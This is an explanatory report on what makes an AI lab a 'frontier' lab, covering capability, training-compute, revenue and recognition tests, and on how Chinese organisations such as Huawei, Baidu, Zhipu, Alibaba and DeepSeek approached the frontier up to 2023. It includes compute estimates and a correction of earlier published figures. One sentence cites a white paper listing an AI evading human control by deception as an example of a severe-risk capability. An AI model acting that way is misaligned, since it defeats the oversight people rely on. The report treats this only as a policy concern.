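# Frontier AI labs in China: which organisations qualify, and how fast they approached the frontier

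## What makes an AI lab a frontier lab

A frontier AI lab is an organisation that trains general-purpose AI models at or near the best capability available at the time. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind qualify by almost any definition. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Zhipu (renamed Z.ai in 2025) and several other companies in China also train their own large models, but since 2023 analysts have disagreed about how far these models trail the leading American ones and which of the companies belong in the same class as their US rivals. The disagreement is partly about facts and partly about the word "frontier". Lawmakers, industry bodies and researchers variously define it by a model's capability, the amount of computation used to train it, the size of the company, or the standing that governments give the company at international meetings, so a lab can qualify under one definition and not another.

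### How a large language model is made

Most of the systems at issue are large language models. These are neural networks, mathematical functions with billions of adjustable numbers (called parameters, or weights), and they work on text cut into tokens, which are words or parts of words. According to *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), a white paper by researchers from universities, think tanks and AI companies, developers usually take a large and broad collection of text, including computer code, and adjust the parameters until the model is good at predicting the next token. This simple exercise also teaches the model to translate, summarise, answer questions and program. The white paper uses the wider term "foundation model" for any model that learns from broad data and that developers can adapt to many tasks.

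Developers call that first large run pre-training. In post-training, they train the model further on examples of good answers, and often by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries a task many times and training strengthens whatever led to success. Post-training shapes how a model reasons and how well it follows instructions. It used to take a small share of the total computation, but that share has grown with reasoning models, which write out long intermediate steps before they answer.

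Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. *What Are Frontier AI Models*, an explainer from the US think tank Third Way, compares this total to the number of times the beads move on an abacus. Chip speed, which matters for export controls, is measured in operations per second.

A developer can keep a finished model's weights private and sell access over the internet, or publish the weights so that others can download the model, run it and train it further. Models with published weights are called open-weight models.

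Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Any one benchmark covers a narrow range of skills and stops being informative when the best models get nearly everything right. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, therefore combines many benchmarks statistically into a single score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). OpenAI's GPT-4 (March 2023) scores 125.8 and its GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150.0. Researchers can then measure the distance between two countries' models as a score gap, the difference in points on a given date, or as a lag, the time between the leader reaching a score and the follower reaching it.

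### Capability relative to the best model of the day

The test closest to the ordinary meaning of "frontier" compares a model with the best existing one. On July 26, 2023, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the safe development of advanced models. Their joint announcement, published by Anthropic as *Frontier Model Forum* (2023) and by Google under the same title, defines a frontier model as a large machine-learning system that can handle many kinds of task and is more capable than "the most advanced existing models". Membership was open to organisations that develop and deploy such models, show a strong commitment to safety and are willing to contribute to the Forum's work.

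Read literally, the founding definition is very hard to meet, because only a lab whose model sets a new record qualifies. According to Epoch AI data through December 2025, every model at the top of the ECI since 2023 came from the United States. On that index, no Chinese lab would have met the definition at any point in the period, and most American labs would not have met it for most of that time.

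The Forum has since loosened the wording. For purposes of membership, the Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission* page now counts a general-purpose model as a frontier model if it outperforms all other models that have been in wide deployment for at least 12 months. The Forum describes this as intentionally broader than the current state of the art, so that more organisations can take part. In effect the new rule turns a lag into a pass mark: a lab qualifies if it is less than about a year behind. Epoch AI puts the average distance of Chinese models behind US ones since 2023 at seven months, with a minimum of four and a maximum of 14. On those numbers a leading Chinese lab would usually have been inside the Forum's window and sometimes outside it, while never meeting the definition of 2023. (The Forum's other conditions, on safety and cooperation, are a separate matter.)

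*Frontier AI Regulation* appeared in the same month as the Forum's announcement and is often cited with it, but it defines frontier models by the danger they could pose. Anderljung and colleagues use the term for highly capable foundation models that could have dangerous capabilities sufficient to pose severe risks to public safety, such as helping a non-expert design and make a biological weapon, or evading human control by deception. They chose the word "could" because they want rules to apply before anyone knows whether a model is dangerous. They treat being ahead of all earlier models only as a proxy for having such capabilities. Because nobody can reliably predict when these will appear, they think it prudent to assume that the next state-of-the-art models might have them. Some of them preferred to define frontier development directly, as work that aims at new and broad capabilities.

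A definition of frontier models based on danger will diverge over time from one based on rank. *Regulating the AI Frontier*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, points out that a risk-based category will eventually include models far behind the state of the art, which is not what people ordinarily mean by a frontier. This happens because the danger threshold stays fixed while the best models improve. That is acceptable for a regulator, perhaps even desirable, but it makes the category a poor guide to which Chinese labs are near the frontier, because a lab could build a dangerous model years after its competitors did.

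Whether a lab qualifies can also depend on which capabilities are measured. The Forum's current definition allows either conventional benchmarks or assessments of high-risk capabilities, and a model may do well in mathematics and badly in offensive hacking. The US government has chosen to measure cyber capabilities. Executive Order 14409, printed in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs agencies to build a classified process for benchmarking them. The Director of the National Security Agency will set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* gives August 1, 2026 as the deadline for that definition. Participation is voluntary. Developers may give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they release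 it to other trusted partners, and the order states that it does not create a licensing requirement. Because the tests are classified, nobody outside the process can apply this criterion to Chinese labs or any others.

### Thresholds of training compute

Legislators have mostly counted operations rather than measured capability. *Frontier AI Regulation*, by Anderljung and colleagues, had already suggested this in an appendix, giving 10^26 FLOP (a one followed by 26 zeros) as an example threshold. It estimated that a training run of that size would cost nearly $100 million or more in compute alone at the prices of the time. The paper gives three practical reasons for such a threshold: compute correlates with the breadth and depth of a model's abilities; before training, a company can calculate how much compute it will use but cannot know what the model will be able to do; and anyone who can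 pay for a run of that size can also pay for compliance.

Three months later, the 10^26 figure entered American policy. Executive Order 14110 of October 30, 2023 (Federal Register, 2023) required companies to report to the government on "dual-use foundation models". These are broadly trained models with at least tens of billions of parameters that perform well, or that someone could easily modify to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order set an interim reporting threshold of 10^26 operations until the Secretary of Commerce defined technical conditions, with a lower threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. It also covered computing clusters with a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second, which at full speed would reach 10^26 operations in under 12 days.

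The order also instructed the Secretary to propose rules requiring American cloud providers to report any foreign person who used their machines to train a large model with potential for malicious hacking. It again set the provisional threshold at 10^26 operations. A new executive order revoked the order on January 20, 2025, according to the White House's *House Document 119-28* (2025), a letter to the Speaker of the House.

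California then put the number into law with SB 53 in September 2025. The statute defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. A "frontier developer" is a person who has trained, or begun to train, such a model. New York and Illinois have adopted matching thresholds, according to Maldonado's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*.

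The European Union's threshold is ten times lower than California's. Under *Article 51* of the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", and therefore to pose systemic risk, when its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that the figure was meant to capture the most advanced models, which then came from a handful of companies, and estimates that a training run at the threshold costs tens of millions of euros. The European rule is also softer than California's because, as Maldonado notes, a developer may rebut the presumption by showing that its model is less capable than the most advanced models, which the Act uses to define high-impact capabilities.

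### Estimating compute: the case of DeepSeek-V3

Few companies publish their training compute, but outsiders can often estimate it with a simple rule:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

The six is the approximate number of operations that training performs per parameter for each token. To process a token, the network multiplies by each parameter once and adds the result to a running sum, which makes two operations. The backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change, takes about four more. The rule leaves out some smaller computations, such as relating each token to the others in a long text. It also covers only the final model's training, so it excludes failed runs and preliminary experiments, which can use a good deal of a lab's computing power.

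The word "active" matters for the model that made DeepSeek famous. DeepSeek-V3, of December 2024, is a mixture-of-experts model: for each token the network uses only some of its parts, which lowers the computation per token. DeepSeek's technical report gives 671 billion parameters in total, of which 37 billion are active for any one token, and 14.8 trillion tokens of pre-training text. The rule therefore gives

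6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

Using all 671 billion parameters by mistake would give about 6 × 10^25, eighteen times too much and enough to place DeepSeek-V3 above the European threshold. Epoch AI estimates 3.4 × 10^24 and marks the figure "confident". For GPT-4, whose size OpenAI has not published, it estimates 2.1 × 10^25, marked "likely". DeepSeek-V3 thus took about a sixth of the computation of GPT-4, which is almost two years older. It used about a third of the European threshold and about a thirtieth of the thresholds in the Californian law and the revoked executive order. R1, the reasoning model that DeepSeek built on V3 and released in January 2025, is also below all three thresholds with post-training included, at 4.0 × 10^24 by Epoch's estimate.

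DeepSeek-V3 was therefore not a frontier model by any of the compute tests, but its capability needs to be judged separately. The table lists Epoch's compute estimates and capability scores for DeepSeek-V3 and four other models.

| Model and version | Training compute (FLOP) | Epoch's confidence | ECI | Above 10^25 (EU)? | Above 10^26 (California)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | likely | 125.8 | yes | no |
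| DeepSeek-V3, March 2025 | 3.4 × 10^24 | confident | 136.5 | no | no |
| Grok 3 beta, April 2025 | 3.5 × 10^26 | likely | 138.7 | yes | yes |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | speculative | 150.0 | yes | no |
| Qwen3-Max, September 2025 | 1.5 × 10^25 | speculative | 145.3 | yes | no |

DeepSeek-V3's score is for an updated version released in March 2025, and it is more than ten points above GPT-4's. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released a month earlier, scored higher, at 141.6, and Epoch AI's uncertainty ranges for the two models do not overlap. The March version fails the Forum's 2023 definition but probably passes the current, twelve-month one, because it beats Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which scored 130.0 and was less than a year old, having been released in June 2024. These results rest on one index, and other measures could give different ones.

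Grok 3, from Elon Musk's company xAI, shows even more clearly that compute is a weak yardstick. It took roughly a hundred times as much computation as DeepSeek-V3 and scores about two points higher, a difference within the margin of error. Epoch's estimate for GPT-5, which it calls speculative, implies that OpenAI's 2025 flagship was not a frontier model under Californian law, even though it scored eleven points higher than a model that was.

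### How a fixed number ages

When President Biden's order introduced the 10^26 threshold, no model on the market had crossed it. According to Maldonado, Grok 3 was the first to do so, in February 2025. Maldonado also cites an Epoch projection that roughly 30 notable models will exceed the threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. A rule meant for a handful of systems would then also cover many that are far behind the best models of the time.

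A training-compute threshold can also miss highly capable models. As training methods improve, the same number of operations yields a more capable model. Anderljung and colleagues foresaw this and suggested lowering the threshold by a formula as new models do better on standard benchmarks. Distillation, which trains one model on the outputs of a more capable one, can let a lab reach high capability with little compute of its own. Reasoning models do much of their computation when answering questions, which a count of training operations leaves out.

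Raising the threshold would answer the complaint that it covers too many ordinary models, but lowering it would answer the complaint that it misses strong ones. No single figure can resolve both, which is probably the best argument for using compute as a first filter, as the European rule does, rather than as a definition. The European Commission can amend its thresholds to reflect the state of the art. In California, the Department of Technology must recommend by January 1, 2027, and every year after that, whether to update the definitions, and must consider whether people other than the developer could verify that a model is covered.

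A compute threshold is especially ambiguous for Chinese labs, which may fall short because they are behind or because they have few advanced chips and have learned to use less computation. DeepSeek-V3 fell short at least partly for the second reason, since its design saved computation throughout.

### Size of company and official recognition

SB 53 has a revenue threshold as well as a compute threshold. In the text held by AGORA, a "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had annual gross revenues above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. Only large frontier developers must publish a full framework for managing catastrophic risk. Smaller frontier developers must publish a shorter transparency report with each new model. The legislature said it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier.

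Under this law, a company must meet the compute condition to be a frontier developer, whatever its revenue. Revenue would also be a poor guide to technical standing. The affiliates clause covers companies under common control, so a modest AI team inside Alibaba or Tencent would count as large because of the group's revenue from online shopping or games, while an independent start-up with a better model might not. The revenue test reflects a judgement about which companies can bear the cost of regulation.

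Governments have also, in effect, drawn up lists of frontier labs. In November 2023 the United Kingdom held a summit on frontier AI safety at Bletchley Park, and the British government's list of participants included Alibaba, Tencent, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the Chinese government. At the follow-up summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, voluntary promises to assess the risks of their most advanced models and publish how they would manage those risks. Zhipu was the only Chinese signatory.

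An invitation shows that the host government considered a company important enough to include, a decision also influenced by diplomacy. A signature shows that the company was willing to sign. Neither involves an examination of the company's models. DeepSeek was not on the British list and did not sign in Seoul, but seven months after Seoul it released a model that drew more attention abroad than any earlier Chinese model. Recognition is therefore useful evidence of how governments saw the field in 2023 and 2024, but weak evidence of which companies were ahead.

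### Models that nobody outside can see

All of these tests work best on released models. Outsiders cannot run benchmarks on a model that exists only inside a lab, and they cannot apply the rule of six without knowing the number of parameters and tokens. Epoch AI's data list the training compute of Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, two leading American models of late 2025, as "unknown" even though both have been released, whereas DeepSeek itself published the figures for V3. Compute estimates are therefore often firmer for Chinese open-weight models than for competing American models.

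California's law covers unreleased models, because a company becomes a frontier developer when it begins a large enough training run. Large frontier developers must also send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks of using their models internally. But the text in AGORA shows that the statute exempts those summaries from public-records requests, so outsiders can't use them to compare labs. Published comparisons can only measure released models, and a company that releases a model as soon as it is ready will look closer to the frontier than one that holds its best model back for half a year. If American labs hold models back longer than Chinese labs do, the lag measured between release dates will be shorter than the actual lag.

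## Who was training large models in China by the end of 2023

At the end of 2023, at least sixteen organisations in China were training their own general-purpose models or preparing to: seven large companies, seven start-ups and two public research institutes. Some had started long before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. They followed the example of GPT-3, which OpenAI announced in May 2020 with 175 billion parameters, and for two years Chinese developers mainly tried to build larger models. They succeeded several times, but a model's parameter count was a poor guide to how much training it had received or what it could do.

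### Bigger than GPT-3

Huawei was first, in April 2021, with PanGu-α, a 207-billion-parameter model it developed with Peking University, the state-backed Peng Cheng Lab in Shenzhen and a start-up called Recurrent AI. GPT-3 had been trained mainly on English and OpenAI gave only limited access to it, so Zeng, Ren and colleagues (*PanGu-α*, 2021) set out to make a Chinese counterpart. They filtered nearly 80 terabytes of raw data down to 1.1 terabytes of Chinese text and trained the model on 2,048 Ascend 910 processors, Huawei's own AI chip. The training error was still falling when the run ended, and they describe their models as "still under-trained". They systematically tested reading comprehension and question answering only in two smaller versions, with 2.6 and 13 billion parameters. For the largest version, they report how well it predicts unseen text and show samples of its writing.

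In October 2021 the server maker Inspur announced Yuan 1.0, a model with 245.7 billion parameters. Wu, Zhao and colleagues trained it on 180 billion tokens with 2,128 graphics processors (GPUs), then asked people whether a person or the model had written various poems, couplets, news items, stories and dialogues (*Yuan 1.0*, 2021). Across 83 valid questionnaires, people answered correctly 49 per cent of the time, about what guessing would achieve. However, *YUAN 2.0* (2023), the paper on the successor model, reports that Yuan 1.0 struggled with coding, calculation and deriving formulas because its training text contained little material of that kind.

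Baidu followed in December with ERNIE 3.0 Titan, which had 260 billion parameters and was the largest Chinese model of its type. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2021) trained it partly on Baidu's Nvidia V100 chips and partly on Ascend 910s at Peng Cheng Lab. In *ERNIE 3.0 Titan*, they claim record results on 68 datasets, though the model was still being trained when they published.

### Why parameter counts misled

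PanGu-α, Yuan 1.0 and ERNIE 3.0 Titan are dense models, which means that they use every parameter to process every token. Wu Dao 2.0, the most famous Chinese model of 2021, used only some of its parameters for each token. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a non-profit institute with government backing, unveiled it on June 1 of that year. It had 1.75 trillion parameters, ten times as many as GPT-3. According to Global Times' *Beijing AI academy unveils world's largest pre-trained deep learning model* (2021), this broke the record of 1.6 trillion set by Google's Switch Transformer. Tsinghua University, whose professor Jie Tang led the project, also presented it as the world's largest language model.

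Wu Dao 2.0, like DeepSeek-V3, was a mixture-of-experts model. In such a network, a small router sends each token to one or a few of many blocks, called experts, so extra experts add parameters but hardly any computation per token. Tsinghua's Knowledge Engineering Group (KEG), which helped to build Wu Dao, later explained that the builders had reached 1.75 trillion parameters by extending a dense model of 4.8 billion parameters with 480 experts. If each token goes to a single expert per layer, the model uses close to 4.8 billion parameters per token, while GPT-3, which has fewer parameters in total, uses about 36 times as many.

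DeepSeek-V3 showed three and a half years later that sparse models of this kind can be very good. But in 2021 nobody had shown that their ability grew in proportion to their parameter counts, and the people behind Wu Dao said so. In an interview with Zeta Alpha (2021), a Dutch research software company, Tang said that a mixture-of-experts model with more parameters "is not guaranteed" to perform better. His colleague Jiaao He, who wrote the software that made the training possible, called the general ability of such models "still unclear". GPT-3 had become famous for doing new tasks without first being trained for them, and Wu and colleagues knew of no mixture-of-experts model that anyone had tested in this way.

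*Recent Trends in China's Large Language Model Landscape* (Ding and Xiao, 2023) adds that BAAI used the name Wu Dao 2.0 for a series of models, though news reports had credited a single program with all their abilities. The series included a language model, an image generator, a system for matching pictures with text, and M6, a joint project of Alibaba and Tsinghua. No paper clearly described the 1.75-trillion-parameter model, so outsiders could not assess it.

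Other headline parameter counts also overstate the scale of training. Alibaba trained its 10-trillion-parameter M6-10T of October 2021 on 512 V100 chips in ten days. Even at the chip's full rated speed of 125 trillion operations per second, which no real training run reaches, that makes at most 5.5 × 10^22 FLOP, less than a fifth of GPT-3's total. BaGuaLu, which researchers from Tsinghua, BAAI, Alibaba and the state-backed Zhejiang Lab ran on a Sunway supercomputer in 2022, had 14.5 trillion parameters. The 174 trillion often cited for it is the model size the system could train.

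The contest over model size faded after March 2022, when DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, showed with its Chinchilla model that developers had been training their models on too little text for their size. Ding and Xiao write that more training data may matter as much as more parameters.

### GLM-130B and the level of GPT-3

GLM-130B is the clearest case of a Chinese team matching GPT-3, though it was half the size of ERNIE 3.0 Titan and much less celebrated. Tsinghua KEG conceived it in December 2021 as a dense model for Chinese and English that anyone could download. The group had trouble finding computing power because no organisation wanted to pay for such a large project and then give the model away. It tried Huawei's Ascend chips, Chinese-made Hygon processors, a Sunway machine and Nvidia hardware. On April 26, 2022, Zhipu, a start-up with roots in the same group, offered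 to sponsor the computing, and training began ten days later.

The run was hard to keep stable. *GLM-130B* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2022) reports that more than 30 preliminary trials at this scale failed. The team found that training usually collapsed a few steps after a sudden jump in the gradients, the values used to update each parameter. Most of the jumps began in the embedding layer, which turns tokens into numbers, so the team scaled that layer's gradients down to a tenth of their size. Training diverged only three times in the final run.

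By July 3, 2022, the model had processed 400 billion tokens, half of them Chinese and half English. All its parameters are active, so the rule of six applies directly:

6 × (130 × 10^9) × (400 × 10^9) ≈ 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP.

Sun and colleagues also give 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP for GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. So GLM-130B matched GPT-3's training compute a little over two years after OpenAI announced that model.

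The hardware gives a second way to estimate the figure. The team had 96 servers with eight Nvidia A100 chips each, 768 in all, each rated at 312 trillion operations per second. Zeng and colleagues report that useful work took up 32.5 per cent of that capacity. Over 58 days without interruption, this would come to 3.9 × 10^23 FLOP. Repeated hardware failures interrupted the run, which probably explains most of the difference.

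On MMLU, a multiple-choice examination in 57 subjects where guessing earns 25 per cent, GLM-130B scored 44.8 per cent, 0.9 points above GPT-3. It also beat ERNIE 3.0 Titan by a wide margin on Chinese tests with half the parameters, although GLM-130B's own developers made the comparison and Baidu had published Titan's results before Titan had finished training. By then, however, the frontier had moved. In April 2022 Google had presented PaLM, which had 540 billion parameters and was trained on 780 billion tokens. Its training took about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, eight times the compute of GLM-130B. Tsinghua KEG estimated that a model of GLM-130B's size needed about ten times more text than the team had been able to give it.

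### What Ding and Xiao found

Ding and Xiao published the first detailed English-language study of the field in April 2023 through the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute in Oxford. They examined 26 models from 2020 to 2022, drawing on the models' papers, the Chinese press and interviews with researchers at leading labs. Besides very large models, their sample includes image and video generators, work by Microsoft's research laboratory in Beijing, and a small language model trained in minutes on one chip.

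They concluded, partly from parameter counts and partly from benchmarks, that the best Chinese models were not far behind Western ones. They also reported that some Chinese models matched or surpassed GPT-3 in compute, and gave Yuan 1.0 and ERNIE 3.0 Titan as examples. Neither example supports that claim. The table compares their compute figures with estimates from the rule of six, where the number of tokens is known.

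| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Rule of six (FLOP) | Ding and Xiao's table (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE 3.0, July 2021 | 10 billion | 375 billion | 2.3 × 10^22 | 2.4 × 10^18 |
| PanGu-α, April 2021 | 207 billion | 40 billion | 5.0 × 10^22 | 5.8 × 10^22 |
| Yuan 1.0, October 2021 | 245.7 billion | 180 billion | 2.7 × 10^23 | 4.1 × 10^23 |
| ERNIE 3.0 Titan, December 2021 | 260 billion | – | – | 4.2 × 10^22 |
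| GLM-130B, July 2022 | 130 billion | 400 billion | 3.1 × 10^23 | 4.6 × 10^22 |

To estimate Yuan 1.0's training compute, Wu and colleagues multiplied the product of its parameters and training tokens by eight instead of six. They did so because they discarded intermediate results to save memory, then computed them again, and they counted the repeated work. This is a fair count of what their machines did, but the usual figure for GPT-3 excludes such repetition. Counted the same way, Yuan 1.0 used about 15 per cent less compute than GPT-3.

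The claim about ERNIE 3.0 Titan rests on a misreading. Sun and colleagues give 28 days on 2,048 V100 chips as an estimate of what it would take to train GPT-3. Ding and Xiao applied that figure to Titan, although their own table lists a number for Titan about seven times lower. For GLM-130B, they seem to have counted 96 chips instead of 96 servers. Ninety-six A100s running at 30 per cent of rated speed for 60 days would produce 4.7 × 10^22 FLOP, almost exactly their entry. Their table therefore lists GLM-130B, the one Chinese model that clearly did match GPT-3, with about a seventh of its real compute.

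Their remarks on scarce compute are better supported. They report that Huawei stopped training PanGu-α after 40 billion tokens, so the model used roughly a sixth of GPT-3's compute. (The schedule Huawei's team published implies about 400 billion tokens, so the low figure depends on the run having ended early.) Alibaba cut the training of its language model PLUG from a planned 120 days to 35. Nvidia's V100 and A100 were the standard chips, and only three of the 26 projects said they used no Nvidia chips.

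Three public laboratories stood out in the study. The Ministry of Science and Technology and the city of Beijing sponsor BAAI, founded in 2018. Zhejiang Lab is a joint venture of a provincial government, a university and Alibaba, and Peng Cheng Lab depends on Guangdong province. The state had previously mainly given researchers grants, but these institutes pooled money, machines and people, and often built the models themselves. Universities supplied much of the talent, while companies contributed engineers, data and chips. BAAI helped develop nine of the study's 26 models, Tsinghua eight, Alibaba seven and Baidu four.

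Jie Tang held posts at both Tsinghua and BAAI while he led Wu Dao and GLM-130B. But state sponsorship had limits, since a start-up paid for GLM-130B's computing. There was also a political motive for building large models in China. OpenAI did not offer GPT-3 there, and one BAAI expert warned in a video that such restrictions could become a "technological blockade".

Tencent, ByteDance, SenseTime and iFlytek do not appear as developers in the sample, although all four announced a large language model within ten months of ChatGPT's release.

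### The field in 2023

In response to ChatGPT, established companies turned research projects into products, and founders with a record in search engines, computer vision or academic research raised money for new firms. The table lists the main organisations with their most important language model of 2023. The last column applies the rule of six where the developer published both inputs. Most dashes mark figures that companies did not publish.

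| Organisation | Founded | Owners or backers | Main model in 2023 | Parameters | Training tokens | Compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Large companies** | | | | | | |
| Baidu | 2000 | listed company | ERNIE 4.0 | – | – | – |
| Alibaba | 1999 | listed company | Qwen-72B | 72 billion | 3 trillion | 1.3 × 10^24 |
| Tencent | 1998 | listed company | Hunyuan | over 100 billion | over 2 trillion | over 1.2 × 10^24, if dense |
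| ByteDance | 2012 | private investors, founders and staff | Skylark, behind the Doubao chatbot | – | – | – |
| Huawei | 1987 | its employees | PanGu-Σ | 1.085 trillion, sparse | 329 billion | – |
| SenseTime | 2014 | listed company | SenseChat | over 100 billion | – | – |
| iFlytek | 1999 | listed company | Spark 3.0 | – | – | – |
| **Start-ups** | | | | | | |
| Zhipu | 2019 | Alibaba, Tencent and others | ChatGLM, first built on GLM-130B | 130 billion | at least 400 billion | at least 3.1 × 10^23 |
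| MiniMax | 2021 | Tencent, the games company miHoYo and others | abab 5.5 | – | – | – |
| Baichuan | 2023 | Alibaba, Tencent, Xiaomi and others | Baichuan 2 | 13 billion | 2.6 trillion | 2.0 × 10^23 |
| Moonshot | 2023 | venture capital | the model behind the Kimi chatbot | – | – | – |
| 01.AI | 2023 | Sinovation Ventures, Alibaba | Yi-34B | 34 billion | 3.1 trillion | 6.3 × 10^23 |
| StepFun | 2023 | venture capital | none released until 2024 | – | – | – |
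| DeepSeek | 2023 | the hedge fund High-Flyer | DeepSeek LLM 67B | 67 billion | 2 trillion | 8.0 × 10^23 |
| **Public institutes** | | | | | | |
| BAAI | 2018 | national ministry and city of Beijing | Aquila2 | 34 billion | – | – |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | 2020 | city of Shanghai | InternLM, with SenseTime | 104 billion | 1.6 trillion | 1.0 × 10^24 |

The models were smaller than those of 2021 and were trained on far more tokens. Yi-34B has about a seventh of the parameters of Yuan 1.0 and was trained on seventeen times as many tokens. This shift followed the Chinchilla finding that earlier large models were too big for the amount of data they were trained on. The smaller models also took less compute to run. Huawei was the exception with PanGu-Σ, a sparse model of over a trillion parameters that it developed from PanGu-α.

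How much a lab disclosed depended more on its business strategy than on its ability. Alibaba, 01.AI, Baichuan and DeepSeek published weights and wanted developers to adopt them, so they also published model sizes and token counts. Baidu, ByteDance, Moonshot and MiniMax sold access or ran consumer apps, and disclosed little. Outsiders can therefore rank the Chinese labs of 2023 by compute only among those that published weights.

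Several of the start-ups had ties to the older research network. Zhipu came out of Tang's group at Tsinghua, and Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, had co-written the paper that introduced the GLM method. MiniMax's founder, Yan Junjie, had been an executive at SenseTime. Wang Xiaochuan of Baichuan had created the search engine Sogou, Kai-Fu Lee of 01.AI had run Google's business in China, and Jiang Daxin had left Microsoft to found StepFun.

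During 2024 the Chinese technology press began to call six of these start-ups the "six little tigers" of large models: Zhipu, MiniMax, Baichuan, Moonshot, 01.AI and StepFun. The phrase echoes the "four little dragons" of Chinese AI, an older label for the computer-vision companies SenseTime, Megvii, Yitu and CloudWalk. Journalists first applied the idea to four of the new firms, then added 01.AI and StepFun. The list reflects fame and venture funding rather than any technical threshold. DeepSeek, which relied on its parent company's money and sought no publicity, was not on it.

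### Three hundred models and about forty approvals

Sixteen organisations seems a small number compared with the counts of models reported in 2023, when the Chinese press wrote of a "war of a hundred models". In May, a research institute under the Ministry of Science and Technology counted 79 models with more than a billion parameters. In July, the brokerage CLSA counted at least 130. Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, gave a figure of 238 in November, and by the end of the year people were citing totals above 300.

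Part of the increase was real, since new models appeared every week. The rest depends on what one counts. These are totals of models, and one lab may release many. Alibaba published Qwen in four sizes between August and November, each with a version for conversation. Some totals include narrow systems for banks, hospitals or customer service, and a threshold of a billion parameters is low when a laptop can run a model several times that size. Many entries were also adaptations of another organisation's model. The totals are consistent with at most a few dozen organisations being able to pre-train a large model from scratch.

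Counting only official approvals gives a smaller number. In July 2023 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, and six other agencies issued interim rules for generative AI, which took effect on August 15. A company must undergo a security assessment and register its algorithm if it offers the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion or mobilise people. Until then most companies had limited their chatbots to invited testers or business customers. Baidu, for instance, had introduced ERNIE Bot in March with a waiting list.

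The regulator gave its first approvals at the end of August. Baidu, Zhipu, Baichuan, SenseTime and MiniMax opened their services to the public around August 31, and ByteDance, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Shanghai AI Laboratory were also in the first group. Alibaba was not in that group and opened its chatbot about two weeks later. By late January 2024 the regulator had approved more than 40 models.

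An approval shows that a company had a working product and had satisfied the authorities that it met their content rules, including the requirement to uphold "core socialist values". The regulator did not rank models by ability. The rules also exempt research that a company does not offer to the public in China, so Alibaba could publish the weights of its first Qwen model in early August, weeks before the regulator approved its chatbot. DeepSeek likewise spent most of 2023 training models without a mass-market product.

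### Own base model or somebody else's

A frontier lab trains frontier models itself, so it matters whether a company pre-trained its own base model or further trained an existing one. Both methods can produce a decent chatbot, but further training costs a small fraction of what pre-training does and shows much less about what a lab can do.

In February 2023 the American company Meta released Llama, a family of language models, to researchers, and the weights soon spread online. Llama's training data contained little Chinese, so several Chinese teams adapted the models to the language. IDEA, a research institute in Shenzhen, took the 13-billion-parameter version, added Chinese characters to its vocabulary and continued training it on Chinese and English text. It called the result Ziya-LLaMA. Other teams published similar adaptations, which lengthened the lists of Chinese models.

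As far as outsiders can tell, the organisations in the table pre-trained their own models. The evidence is fairly good for the open models, but for the closed ones there is only the company's word. Tsinghua published the training logs of GLM-130B, and Baichuan released copies of Baichuan 2 from successive stages of its pre-training, so anyone can see how the model improved.

The line became controversial in November 2023, when 01.AI released Yi-34B and the model topped a popular ranking of open models. The developer Eric Hartford pointed out on the model's download page that its architecture was identical to Llama's except for two renamed components. He asked the company to restore the original names so that existing software would work. Some critics concluded that 01.AI had passed off an American model as its own. The company replied that it had trained the model from scratch, and that it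 had changed the names during experiments and neglected to change them back. It then corrected them.

People in the dispute confused a model's architecture with its weights. The architecture is the plan of the network, including how many layers there are, how they connect and which formulas they use. The weights are the values that training produces, and they hold what the model has learned. Developers normally copy published architectures. Llama's was a variant of the design behind GPT-3, and Qwen, Baichuan and DeepSeek LLM also followed Llama's closely in 2023.

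Yi-34B's published dimensions suggest that 01.AI did not copy Llama's weights. The model uses a vocabulary of 64,000 tokens where Llama has 32,000, and its layers are wider than those of the nearest Llama model. Meta had trained a 34-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 but had not released it. 01.AI could therefore not have loaded Llama's weights into Yi and continued training from there. When *The New York Times* reported in February 2024 that 01.AI had built its model on Llama, EleutherAI, a non-profit group that trains open models, published a correction making a similar argument. The episode does show that 01.AI contributed little to model design. The company worked mainly on data and training, which was enough to produce a competitive base model but did not show whether it could invent a new architecture.

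### Who was at the frontier in 2023

No Chinese lab qualified under the strict test of rank, which requires a model better than any existing one. GPT-4, released in March 2023, remained ahead through the end of the year. Baidu came closest to disputing this. When Li presented ERNIE 4.0 in October, he said it was not inferior to GPT-4 in any respect, but Baidu published neither the model's size nor a technical report that would have let others check his claim.

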